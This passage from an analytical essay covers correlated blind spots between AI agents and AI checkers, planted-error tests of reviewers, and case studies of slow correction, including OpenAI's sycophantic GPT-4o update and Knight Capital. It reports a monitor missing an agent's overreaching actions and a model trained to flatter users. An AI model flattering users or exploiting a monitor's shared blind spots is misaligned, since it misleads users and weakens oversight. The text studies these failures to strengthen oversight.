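The flaw rate is how often the builder makes a flaw, and the miss rate is how often the checker overlooks one. The covariance measures how far the two rise together from task to task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard. On easy tasks the builder makes a flaw 2% of the time, and the checker misses 2% of flaws. On hard tasks both figures are 18%. Both averages are 10%, so independence would let flaws through in 1% of tasks. The true figure is

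0.5 × 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.18 × 0.18 = 1.64%.

Here, the same tasks are difficult for both the builder and the checker, but neither has copied the other. If they also learned from the same data, they may share tendencies that lead both to accept a particular mistake as normal.

Ghanem reviews evidence that such overlap is common. In a classic experiment, Knight and Leveson found that 27 programs written independently by people failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs from five AI coding agents, using 23 models, and found that many failed on the same inputs, especially where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Letting three programs vote still cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Nogueira and colleagues compared twelve models on 224 problems and found that a majority vote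 among five programs gave less than half the gain in reliability that independent errors would have allowed.

Using different models therefore helps, but less than simple multiplication suggests. Goel and colleagues, whom Ghanem also cites, found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. Buying the builder and the checker from different vendors may not solve this, because vendors train on much of the same public material. Ghanem's wider claim, that AI systems which write, defend and test software will all fail together, is a hypothesis that nobody has measured directly.

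A person and a machine may overlap less in what they miss. In Anthropic's study, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and its performance did not decline over a session. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that it allowed. These counts imply that both missed 110 of the 1,053 commands, or 10.4%. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 9.5%, so the overlap was only slightly greater than expected by chance.

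The testers still added very little. With the testers, the machine would have blocked 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% on its own. Even an independent second reviewer is of little use if they miss 86% of errors.

The study doesn't answer the more important question of whether the check tends to miss the same problems as the agent it supervises, because the research firm planted the dangerous commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The check missed 17% of these, compared with 11% of the planted commands. The check and the agent could be missing the same problems, but the difference could equally come from a different version of the check, a different kind of error or chance, since 17% of 52 is only nine actions. Anthropic warned at the time that the check was no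 substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high.

Checkers that work differently are more likely to be independent. A program that detects memory errors as software runs does not share a language model's tendencies, and neither does a mathematical proof. But each checks only the properties someone specified. A checker could correctly prove that Wiener's bottle factory was maximising its output, even though doing so would bankrupt the owner. Ghanem concludes that people do not need to approve every action, but someone must decide what the system is for, answer for its effects and be able to stop it.

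A reviewer who reads the machine's verdict first tends to adopt its assumptions and may then miss the same errors. The reviewer can avoid this by recording a judgement before seeing the machine's, at least on a random sample of cases. This takes longer than approving a verdict, and the operator has to subtract the extra time from review capacity.

Machine review has not yet removed the pressure on human reviewers. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78% of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made them faster. But those who used AI reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who did not, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are the most likely to turn to it.

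### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An operator can test whether reviewers are still checking by planting known errors among the ordinary cases and counting how many they catch. Approval rates and review times cannot settle this, because shorter reviews and fewer disagreements could mean either that the reviewers have stopped looking or that the system has improved. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi call the planted errors *canaries* and suggest that a missed one could prompt a break, a change of task or more training.

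A test needs enough planted errors to estimate a team's miss rate usefully. If a team misses 10 out of 100, its true miss rate probably lies between 5% and 18%. If it misses 2 out of 20, the plausible range is 1% to 32%, which could describe either an excellent team or a poor one. Reviewing 100 planted errors at six minutes each takes 10 hours. The operator should spread them across the working day to reveal any decline late in a shift, and should make sure that approving a planted error has no real effect. In Anthropic's study, for example, only the text on the tester's screen changed.

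Operators should test machine reviewers in the same way, but with one more comparison. Ghanem proposes dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the builder's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws from an independent source. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 10% of flaws planted by outside engineers and 30% of flaws made by the builder. The ratio is 3, so an operator who relied only on the planted flaws would underestimate the number of missed flaws by a factor of three. A ratio near 1 means the reviewer misses both kinds of flaw about equally often. The operator has to repeat the test after each update to either model.

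As in drills, planted errors may be more obvious than real ones, and reviewers who know their scores affect their pay may learn to spot planted errors instead of real ones. Recording each person's misses is also a form of workplace surveillance. An operator can reduce these problems by copying real past errors and by using the results to adjust workloads, not to rank staff.

Planted errors can also be used to measure review capacity. Suppose a reviewer catches nine out of ten planted errors when handling 6 or 8 cases an hour, but only six out of ten when handling 10. The queue formula should then use 8 an hour, although the reviewer can clear 10. If 7.9 cases arrive each hour, a case reviewed at that rate takes an average of 10 hours from arrival to decision. At 10 an hour, the average is under half an hour, but the reviewer misses four times as many errors.

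## Past failures and how long they took to correct

The stockbroker Knight Capital needed 45 minutes to stop a faulty trading program in 2012. The Dutch tax authority took about seven years to switch off a model that had treated nationality as a sign of risk. In these cases and three others, the delays occurred at different stages of correction, and a warning often came long before anyone acted on it.

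### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its order router sent millions of unwanted orders to the market, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The router did not learn from its results, so it had no loop period or growth factor, but the case shows how people try to correct a very fast automated system.

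The details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US financial regulator that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. The router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function called Power Peg had once done the same. It counted the shares already traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete, which made it a simple balancing loop. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which from then on would have kept sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

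In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg, old code that Knight meant to delete at the same time. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. Knight had installed the code in stages over several days, but the exchange's programme only began on 1 August, so the early stages probably could not have exposed the fault.

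When the market opened at 9:30 that morning, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system recorded that customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, at about 1,500 a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

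The first signs had appeared at 8:01, when an internal system began sending staff emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. At the opening, senior employees noticed large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But that limit was not linked to the router, and the monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

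Detection took little time once trading began. Knight spent most of the 45 minutes on diagnosis because it had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the cause while the orders continued. They apparently suspected the new code, and they removed it from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then started running Power Peg as well.

The rollback restored a version with a hidden fault. Disconnecting the router would not have required knowing the cause. If the loss had built up evenly, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited it to about $50 million. Knight also paid $12 million to settle the charges. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under a rule on brokers' access to markets.

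### Five days, or several months, at OpenAI

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

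OpenAI trains models like GPT-4o by having them write answers, scoring the answers with several reward signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users' reactions to one version then helped shape the next, which created a feedback loop. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so each cycle took roughly two months, and people approved each release.

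OpenAI had tested most of the changes in the GPT‑4o update separately, and each had looked beneficial. Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI account from the same week, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's formal tests did not detect the sycophancy. The evaluation results looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. The trial could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured approval, which was much the same quantity that the training had rewarded. None of OpenAI's release checks tested for sycophancy.

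Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. The *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the version too eager to flatter and to keep conversations going. Staff opened a channel to discuss the problem. But users in the trial were more likely to return each day, and managers released the version. OpenAI later said that releasing it was the wrong decision.

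Users complained almost at once. After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concluded on Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the instructions that the model receives before every conversation, which reduced the harm within hours. On Monday it began a full rollback. The correction took about five days: roughly three to detect and diagnose the problem, a few hours to decide what to do, and about 24 hours to complete the rollback.

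The period is longer if it includes the version that OpenAI restored. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and these included the restored version, from March. The rollback removed the latest deviation but left most of the earlier one in place. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Company leaders had been receiving strange emails since March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did. OpenAI did not release a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August.

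The harm is hard to measure. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with it in 2025. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The April version was in use for only a few days, so it cannot account for all of these cases, and a case report does not establish how far the chatbot caused a crisis.

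The pressure that led to the mistake also returned. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and shared a link to goals that included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Years of argument at Facebook

In January 2018, Facebook changed how it ranked posts in its News Feed. Mosseri (2018), in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing*, said the purpose was to connect people more and have them consume less media alone. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* report based on leaked documents, says Facebook also made the change because comments, likes and shares had declined through 2017 and it feared that people would eventually leave.

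A points score called *meaningful social interactions* was the proxy for both aims. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a share without text 5, and a substantial comment or share 30, with multipliers for how closely people were connected. Before multipliers, a post with 40 substantial angry comments therefore earned 1,200 points, more than one with 1,000 likes.

Facebook's software could re-rank a user's feed at every visit, but people set the ranking weights and changed them only every year or two. The more important loop ran through publishers and politicians, who saw which posts did well and made more like them. One Polish party estimated that a change to the ranking had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, told Facebook that his staff felt pressure to make bad content or underperform.

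Peretti and the parties had an interest in blaming Facebook, since the change had cost many publishers traffic. Shaw's *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement* provides better evidence, using Meta's own data on American users from 2017 to 2019. Shaw estimated how far the change increased *homophily*, the tendency of users to receive posts from people who share their views. For every 1% increase in homophily, unreliable articles' lead in engagement over reliable ones grew by 0.41%. The method assumes that the change affected news only through homophily, but Facebook also altered the rewards for comments and shares, which may explain some of the effect.

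Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in the *Washington Post* article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that when Facebook made an emoji reaction worth five likes in 2017, one employee warned that favouring controversial posts could encourage spam and abuse. In the summer of 2018, repeated surveys found that many users thought their feeds had got worse. By 2019, Facebook's data scientists had confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation.

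From then on, the delay was mainly in deciding whether to act. In July 2019, staff proposed cutting the weight of several reactions, including the angry one, but managers rejected a worldwide change at the last minute. In September 2020, fourteen months after the proposal, Facebook reduced the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Users then received less misinformation and less graphic violence, and they used Facebook as much as before, so the delay appears to have had no benefit.

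One part of Facebook's ranking formula favoured posts that a long chain of people seemed likely to share. In early 2020, Facebook removed this part for health and civic posts after tests showed that doing so reduced false content. Staff proposed going further that April. According to an internal memo, Mark Zuckerberg was open to a test, but would not adopt the change if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions, the proxy that the change was meant to repair.

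Other fixes failed for mechanical reasons. Facebook sometimes halved the score of a post it considered harmful, but scores had no upper limit. The average was a few hundred, while a few posts reached a billion, and halving a score that high still left the post at the top of the feed.

*Political Content in Feeds* (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021), a company page with dated updates, records the later correction. Facebook began testing ways to reduce political content in February 2021. In August it announced that it was giving less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share such posts, and it applied this worldwide in July 2022, four and a half years after the original change.

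Facebook disputes the *Journal*'s account. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), then the company's head of global affairs, called the claim that it systematically ignored inconvenient research "just plain false". He argued that some proposed fixes do more harm than good, and that rejecting an idea is different from ignoring it. A spokesman added that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Both points are reasonable, and leaked memos cannot show how a different formula would have affected politics. But Clegg's argument about harmful fixes does not explain the delay over the angry reaction, where the company's own data showed no loss of activity.

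The remedy had wide side effects. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, examined 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations. Reactions fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, although the organisations posted no less. Reactions to pages such as restaurants and sports leagues rose over the same period, which suggests that the ranking caused the fall, rather than a general loss of interest. The fall was largest for low-quality outlets but also affected high-quality ones. In January 2025, Facebook's parent company, Meta, stopped limiting the reach of political content, and reactions to news began to rise again, especially for low-quality sources. The data end five weeks later, too soon to tell how much of the correction was reversed.

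### Seven years of a Dutch risk model

From 2013, the benefits office of the Dutch tax authority used a *risk classification model* to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff should check. The model estimated the risk that an application was incorrect. If it selected a change to an existing claim, the office kept paying the old amount until an official reviewed the case. About 583,000 households received the benefit, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority.

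Until July 2018, the model used the applicant's nationality as one of its indicators. If it also learned from its own selections, that would make it a feedback loop. Amnesty International's *Xenofobe machines* (2021) describes the model as containing a self-learning algorithm. The English edition, *Xenophobic Machines*, defines such an algorithm as one that learns from experience and changes how it works without a person programming each change. Amnesty concluded that the result was a discriminatory loop in which the model selected foreign nationals more often.

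That conclusion goes further than the label "self-learning" supports. The label describes how a model changes, but not which cases it learns from. A model with nationality among its indicators can also select foreigners more often without any learning.

Suppose 10% of claims are wrong among both Dutch and foreign applicants, and the office checks 100 of 1,000 Dutch claims and 300 of 1,000 foreign ones. It finds 10 errors in the Dutch claims and 30 in the foreign ones. A model that treats every unchecked claim as correct will rate foreign applicants as three times as risky. It then selects more of their claims for checks, which uncover more errors. This is the runaway feedback loop that Ensign and colleagues demonstrated for police patrols. A model trained only on checked claims would estimate a 10% error rate for both groups.

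The official documents show that the office used nationality and that the data protection authority found this unlawful and discriminatory, but they don't show that the model's own selections increased its bias. The Dutch case is therefore strong evidence of slow correction but only suggestive evidence of a reinforcing loop.

An outside body first heard of the problem in April 2017, when the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens received a tip that the benefits office might be processing applicants' dual nationality. Its investigation ended with a report on 16 July 2020, more than three years later. By then the office had removed nationality from the indicators and, in November 2019, had stopped using the model. It stopped because objections and complaints had piled up and it needed the same staff to deal with them, not because of the bias. It abandoned the model for good in July 2020 because the model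 did not comply with data protection law.

Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that tens of thousands of parents and carers, most of them on low incomes, were falsely accused of fraud. The model was one of several causes. Officials decided whom to pursue and often demanded repayment of the whole benefit over a small mistake. Switching off the model did not refund anyone. Heikkila, in Politico, describes a mother whose ordeal lasted nine years and left her with depression and burnout. The scandal brought down the government in January 2021.

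### Pricing algorithms that learn to avoid competition

Many companies let software set their prices. If rivals' programs react to one another, they may keep prices high without anyone agreeing to it. The feedback loop then runs through several firms, none of which has a reason to correct it.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that this can happen in a simulation. Two firms sold similar products, and each used *Q-learning*, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the prices from the previous round. For every combination of remembered prices and possible next price, it kept an estimate of the long-run profit. After each round, it updated the estimate it had just used:

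new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round).

Here α is how fast each program learns, and δ is how much weight it gives future profit. The programs first tried many prices at random, then gradually settled on the prices with the highest estimates.

Calvano and colleagues measured the result as

(actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

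which is 0 under full competition and 1 if the firms price like a single monopolist. Across most settings, the programs reached between 0.7 and 0.9. They had also learned to enforce the high price. When the researchers made one program undercut the other, the rival cut its price as well, and both returned to the old level over the next few rounds. Undercutting therefore did not pay. Nobody had programmed the punishment, and the programs could not communicate except through their prices.

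The result is firm for the simulated market, but real markets have more sellers, and the measure fell to about 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four. Learning was also slow, averaging about 850,000 rounds in the main example. That would take more than a year and a half at one price change a minute, and over 2,300 years at one a day. But a company could train its program in a simulation before using it.

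*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) studied a real market, German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The data did not show which stations had bought it, so the paper inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station altered its prices and how quickly it responded to rivals. Stations that appeared to adopt the software raised their profit margins by an average of 9%, but only if they had competitors nearby. In local markets with two stations, margins did not change if one adopted the software and rose by 28% if both did.

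The rise began about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which is consistent with the programs slowly learning not to undercut each other. Stations without rivals showed no effect, which counts against the simpler explanation that the software just predicts demand better. However, the study infers both the adoption and the learning from prices, and it does not show how the programs worked.

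The best-known legal case concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends a rent for each vacant apartment every day. ProPublica drew wide attention to the software in October 2022. In August 2024, the US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage, and they later added several large landlords as defendants. The plaintiffs alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private data about their leases, and that its software used the data to align their rents. When landlords accepted the recommended rents, the resulting leases became data for later recommendations. RealPage denied wrongdoing and said that customers were free to reject its recommendations, and that the software could recommend lower rents as well as higher ones.

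In November 2025, the Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage that would let the company's software use competitors' private lease data only if the data were at least 12 months old. RealPage would also have to change features that had discouraged price cuts. The age limit adds a year's delay to the feedback loop between competing landlords but does not break it. RealPage did not admit liability and paid no penalty. In a separate class action, more than two dozen landlords had agreed that autumn to pay tenants over $141 million, also without admitting liability. These settlements do not prove that the software raised rents.

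The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in December 2024 that tenants in buildings that used rent-setting software paid an average of $70 a month extra. The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim estimated about $25. They also found that buildings with the software lowered rents faster in bad times, so part of its effect is to make rents respond better to demand.

State legislators acted without waiting for proof in court. Since December 2025, New York has banned landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates prices among them. RealPage challenged that law as a restriction on free speech. California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to every industry. It bans firms from using shared pricing algorithms as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing a business into adopting the recommended price.

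### Where the time went

| Case | Loop period | Harm began | First known warning | Decision to correct | Correction in force | Longest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | None (no learning) | 9:30 a.m., 1 August 2012 | 8:01 a.m. that day | About 10:15 a.m. | About 10:15 a.m. | Diagnosis |
| GPT-4o, April version | About 2 months | 24 April 2025 | Before release, from testers | 27 April 2025 | 29 April 2025 | Detection |
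| ChatGPT's flattery in general | About 2 months | By March 2025 | March 2025, from users' emails | After the April rollback | August 2025 | Action |
| Facebook, angry reactions | 1–2 years between changes of weights | 2017 | 2017, from staff | 2020 | September 2020 | Decision |
| Facebook, comments and shares on political posts | 1–2 years between changes of weights | January 2018 | Summer 2018, from surveys | August 2021 | July 2022 | Decision |
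| Dutch risk model | Not established | 2013 | April 2017, from a tip | 2018 (nationality), 2020 (model) | July 2020 | Detection |
| RealPage | 1 day | Disputed | October 2022, from the press | 2025, by settlement and state laws | From December 2025, in some states | Decision |

The limited speed of human thinking only partly explains why faster systems took longer to correct relative to their speed. At Knight, an automatic link between the $2 million limit and the router could have stopped the orders within seconds. Everyone agreed that the trades were unwanted, so the firm did not need to discuss its aims. Faster detection and an automatic stop can solve this kind of failure.

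Reviewers at OpenAI found the fault before release, but managers discounted their advice because the numbers looked better. Faster review would only have given managers the same advice sooner. A rule that let testers block a release would have helped more, and OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping one. The drawback of such a rule is that testers who dislike a change in tone will sometimes hold back a good model.

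People at Facebook disagreed about the objective. Staff who wanted less outrage and executives who wanted more interaction could read the same survey and reach different decisions, so more frequent reviews would have repeated the argument. Experiments were more useful when they directly tested whether reducing outrage would reduce interaction, as the change to the angry reaction eventually did. If Facebook had tried that change on a small share of users in July 2019, it might have learned within weeks that activity would not suffer.

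Staff at the Dutch office reviewed individual claims, but the families were best placed to recognise the harm, and their complaints had no quick route to anyone who could change the model. Checking the selected claims faster would have brought more families into the system sooner. Landlords who used the rent-setting software had no reason to complain, and tenants could not see how it worked. In the rent case, correction had to come from journalists, courts and legislators, who first had to decide whether the software was doing anything wrong.

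The cases also show that more correction may be needed after a decision to reverse a change. Knight's rollback spread the fault, OpenAI's rollback restored a version with a milder form of its own fault, and Facebook's halving of scores left harmful posts at the top. In each case, people assumed the step back would make the system safe and did not test it first.

Five cases cannot establish how often automated systems outrun correction, because failures become public far more often than problems that are quietly fixed. Regulators, leaks and lawsuits exposed most of these cases, and all were large enough to attract attention. Cursor's early repairs to its coding model are known only because the company chose to describe them. Even serious losses can stay obscure. In October 2011, ten months before Knight collapsed, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote live prices and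 lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC recorded the episode only while investigating the much larger loss that followed.

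## Slowing a loop, stopping it and undoing its changes

When a deviation grows faster than people can correct it, an operator can slow the loop, stop it or undo its changes. Slowing the loop gives people more time in each cycle. Stopping it prevents new harm, but someone still has to repair the system and help the people it affected. Undoing changes while the loop is still running can make the fault worse, as happened at Knight Capital when technicians rolled back a change before they had stopped the orders.

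### Longer intervals and smaller steps

The simplest brake is a minimum interval between updates. An operator can calculate it by deciding how many times larger a deviation may become before correction arrives. If that limit is *M* and the growth factor is *g*, then

shortest interval = correction time × ln *g* / ln *M*,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The video platform's deviation grew 5% per cycle, and correction took 30 days. To keep the deviation from growing by more than half, the platform would need at least 3.6 days between updates, so it could retrain every four days. This assumes that growth per cycle stays at 5% on the slower schedule, which the platform would have to check.

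Updating a model less often doesn't necessarily make it worse. In *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, a learned policy updated a model that predicts flight delays after about 1.6% of data batches, while a fixed schedule updated it after 10%. The model's F1 score was higher under the learned policy (0.21 against 0.17). But every version of the model was barely better than guessing at telling late flights from punctual ones, so this is weak evidence about systems that work well.

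An operator can also cap how much the system changes in each cycle. Suppose the platform prevents each daily update from raising the frequency of any category by more than 0.05%. The 1% excess then grows by a fixed amount each day instead of compounding, and reaches 2.5% after 30 days instead of 4.3%. After 90 days it is 5.5%, compared with about 80% without the cap.

The same cap would slow the repair. Removing a 2.5% excess in daily steps of 0.05% takes 50 days, so the cap should not apply to a return to an earlier, tested version. A cap on each step also doesn't prevent drift, because many small steps in one direction add up. The operator also needs a limit on the total distance from a fixed reference version.

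Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, give a theoretical reason to prefer caps to taxes or other incentives. In their model, a firm decides how widely to use a technology that may be harmful and that it cannot withdraw. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it either bears less of the harm than society does or captures more of the gains. They prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result from a cap on use that can rise as evidence arrives and leaves the firm free to choose any level below it.

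The ceiling follows the path the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology directly. A firm that stays below the ceiling must have seen a reason for caution or want to wait for more evidence. Since the firm is more willing than society to take risks, society benefits from that restraint too. The regulator also has no reason to abandon the rule later. However, the proof assumes that the regulator can work out its own best path, and it doesn't show how high to set a particular ceiling.

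### Staged release and error budgets

In a staged release, the operator first sends a small share of cases to the new version and widens its use only if it passes the checks. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) tested a two-stage release. The new model first handles 20% of cases until 300 outcomes are known. If it does well enough, it handles all cases until 600 more outcomes are known, while the old model stays ready to take over.

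Giving the new model only 20% of cases reduces the number of people exposed to it by less than 80%, because evidence also takes longer to collect. In the experiments, each outcome became known 800 cases after the decision. Collecting 300 outcomes at 20% therefore takes 2,300 cases, of which the new model handles 460. If it handled every case from the start, it would make 1,100 decisions before 300 outcomes were known. The staged release cuts exposure by more than half, but only because outcomes arrive late. If outcomes were known at once, both methods would expose 300 cases, though the staged release would spread them over a longer time.

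Staged release also delays good updates. Sadeghian and colleagues calculate that adapting to a change takes about 6,390 cases in their set-up, including those needed to collect training data. If the world changes more often than that, the system never catches up. The lender, which waits a year for repayment data, would need at least three years, one to collect data after the change and one for each stage. It could instead judge new models by payments missed in the first three months, but that would be another proxy.

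These delays hurt performance in the experiments, which used 13 data streams. The score was the number of correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. When the penalty for retraining once equalled the loss from one wrong prediction, dropping the staged release improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams, which is a good reason not to use staged release everywhere. But that penalty is usually too low for real retraining, and the score counted every error equally, so it gave no special weight to avoiding a rare disaster.

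A trial on a few people can also miss effects that appear only at full scale. Competitors won't react if a lender raises rates for 1% of its borrowers, but they might if it raises them for everyone. The trial needs a measure that the loop does not optimise, and OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o update lacked one.

An *error budget* slows a loop in response to its own failures. Software engineers decide in advance how many failures they will tolerate over a period. Once the system has used up that allowance, they release only repairs. Suppose a payment company tolerates 1,000 wrongly blocked payments a month and normally has 20 a day. After ten days, an update raises the figure to 100 a day. The system uses up the remaining 800 in eight days, and the company freezes all changes except repairs on day 18.

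This is a balancing loop, because more failures lead to fewer changes. Its weakness is that it counts only failures that someone detects. A lender's budget would include defaults but not good applicants the lender refused. The freeze must cover automatic retraining as well as engineers' releases, or the retraining loop will keep running while the engineers wait.

### Removing the reward for speed

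Some loops are fast because firms are racing each other, and a firm that slows down alone loses business. This happens on stock exchanges, most of which process orders one at a time as they arrive. Suppose news raises the value of a share from $10.00 to $10.10 while a trader has an open offer to sell at $10.01. The trader tries to cancel the offer, and several fast firms try to buy. The trader usually loses, because the cancellation has to arrive before all of the firms' orders. Traders who post offers protect themselves by quoting worse prices, which costs ordinary investors money. In 2005, firms competed over hundredths of a second, and by 2014 they competed over ten-thousandths.

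Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, propose replacing continuous trading with *frequent batch auctions*, held perhaps every tenth of a second. During each interval, the exchange collects orders without displaying them, then totals the shares wanted and offered at each price. If no buyer offers as much as the lowest seller asks, nothing trades and the orders wait for the next auction. Otherwise, all trades take place at the price where supply meets demand. If not all orders at that price can be filled, those from earlier intervals go first, and those from the same interval share the remainder in proportion to their size. The exchange then publishes the price, the quantity traded, and the total demand and supply at each price.

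In the example, the trader now has until the end of the interval to cancel. If the trader doesn't cancel in time and two fast firms bid $10.09 and $10.10 for the 100 shares, the price is set between their bids. The trader gets almost the full value of the shares because the firms had to compete on price. A speed advantage of a ten-thousandth of a second helps only if the news arrives in the last ten-thousandth of a second before the auction, which happens one time in a thousand.

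In *Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks*, Jagannathan took a sequence of orders from a continuous market and matched them in batches instead. One-second batches produced nearly the same trades and prices as continuous trading, while one-minute batches made price crashes much less severe. But traders who knew they faced one-minute auctions would probably have placed different orders. Jagannathan notes that batch auctions have not caught on and calls for market experiments to find out why.

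### When slower adoption is worth the wait

Slowing a system delays its benefits as well as its harms. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask when the delay is worthwhile for a technology such as generative AI, which could spread through the whole economy. In their model, the technology may eventually cause a disaster, and some sectors that use it will then be unable to switch back. A sector should adopt it when

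extra output now > chance of disaster now × chance of being stuck × loss if stuck.

Suppose a sector would gain $10 million this year by adopting. The chance of a disaster this year is 1%, the chance of being stuck if one happens is one half, and the loss would then be $3 billion. The expected loss is $15 million, which is more than the gain, so the sector should wait. If the chance of disaster falls to 0.5%, the expected loss is $7.5 million and the sector should adopt.

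The chance that the technology is dangerous falls over time because each year without a disaster is some evidence that none is coming. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that it is dangerous, in which case a disaster arrives after 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous is about 8%, and after 40 years about 3%. In their model, the least harmful sectors adopt the technology first, and adoption typically speeds up later.

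In the numerical examples, the old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. The faster-improving technology takes longer to adopt because the damage it could do grows with its capabilities. Its future benefits are also so large that a short delay sacrifices relatively little of them. This result holds only when the damage would exceed the technology's output. When the damage is small, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

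Risk is only part of the reason for the long delays. In these examples the new technology also starts out no better than the old one, so early adopters gain little. The model's equations imply that the first sectors should adopt after about 18 years with the slower-improving technology and about 9 years with the faster-improving one. Faster improvement therefore makes adoption start earlier but finish later.

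Firms that bear only part of the damage from a new technology adopt it too early. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting firms choose freely in sectors where the technology would do the least harm, while keeping it out of the sectors where it would do the most until the risk looks small enough.

Their main assumption is that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) argues that if people learn about harms mainly through use, faster adoption generally becomes better because it reveals them sooner. The case is stronger if people can reverse the adoption. Caution can also have less visible drawbacks. Gans cites Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of implants fell by 35% after it seemed that product liability might be extended.

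The disagreement is therefore largely about whether evidence of harm comes from waiting or from use. Waiting helps if a side effect takes ten years to appear no matter how few people are exposed, but it reveals little if the harm appears only when people misuse a widely available product. Limited use in places where people can switch back provides both kinds of evidence.

### The five-second pause of May 2010

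A *circuit breaker* is a rule that halts activity automatically when a measured quantity crosses a set limit. A *kill switch* lets a person stop the system with one command. The kill switch depends on someone noticing the problem in time, so a loop that can do serious damage in seconds needs a circuit breaker.

By 2:42 p.m. on 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies was down about 3.9%, and it lost another 5.5% in the next five minutes, according to Schapiro (2010), who chaired the SEC. Much of the selling was in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that one fund manager's program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes.

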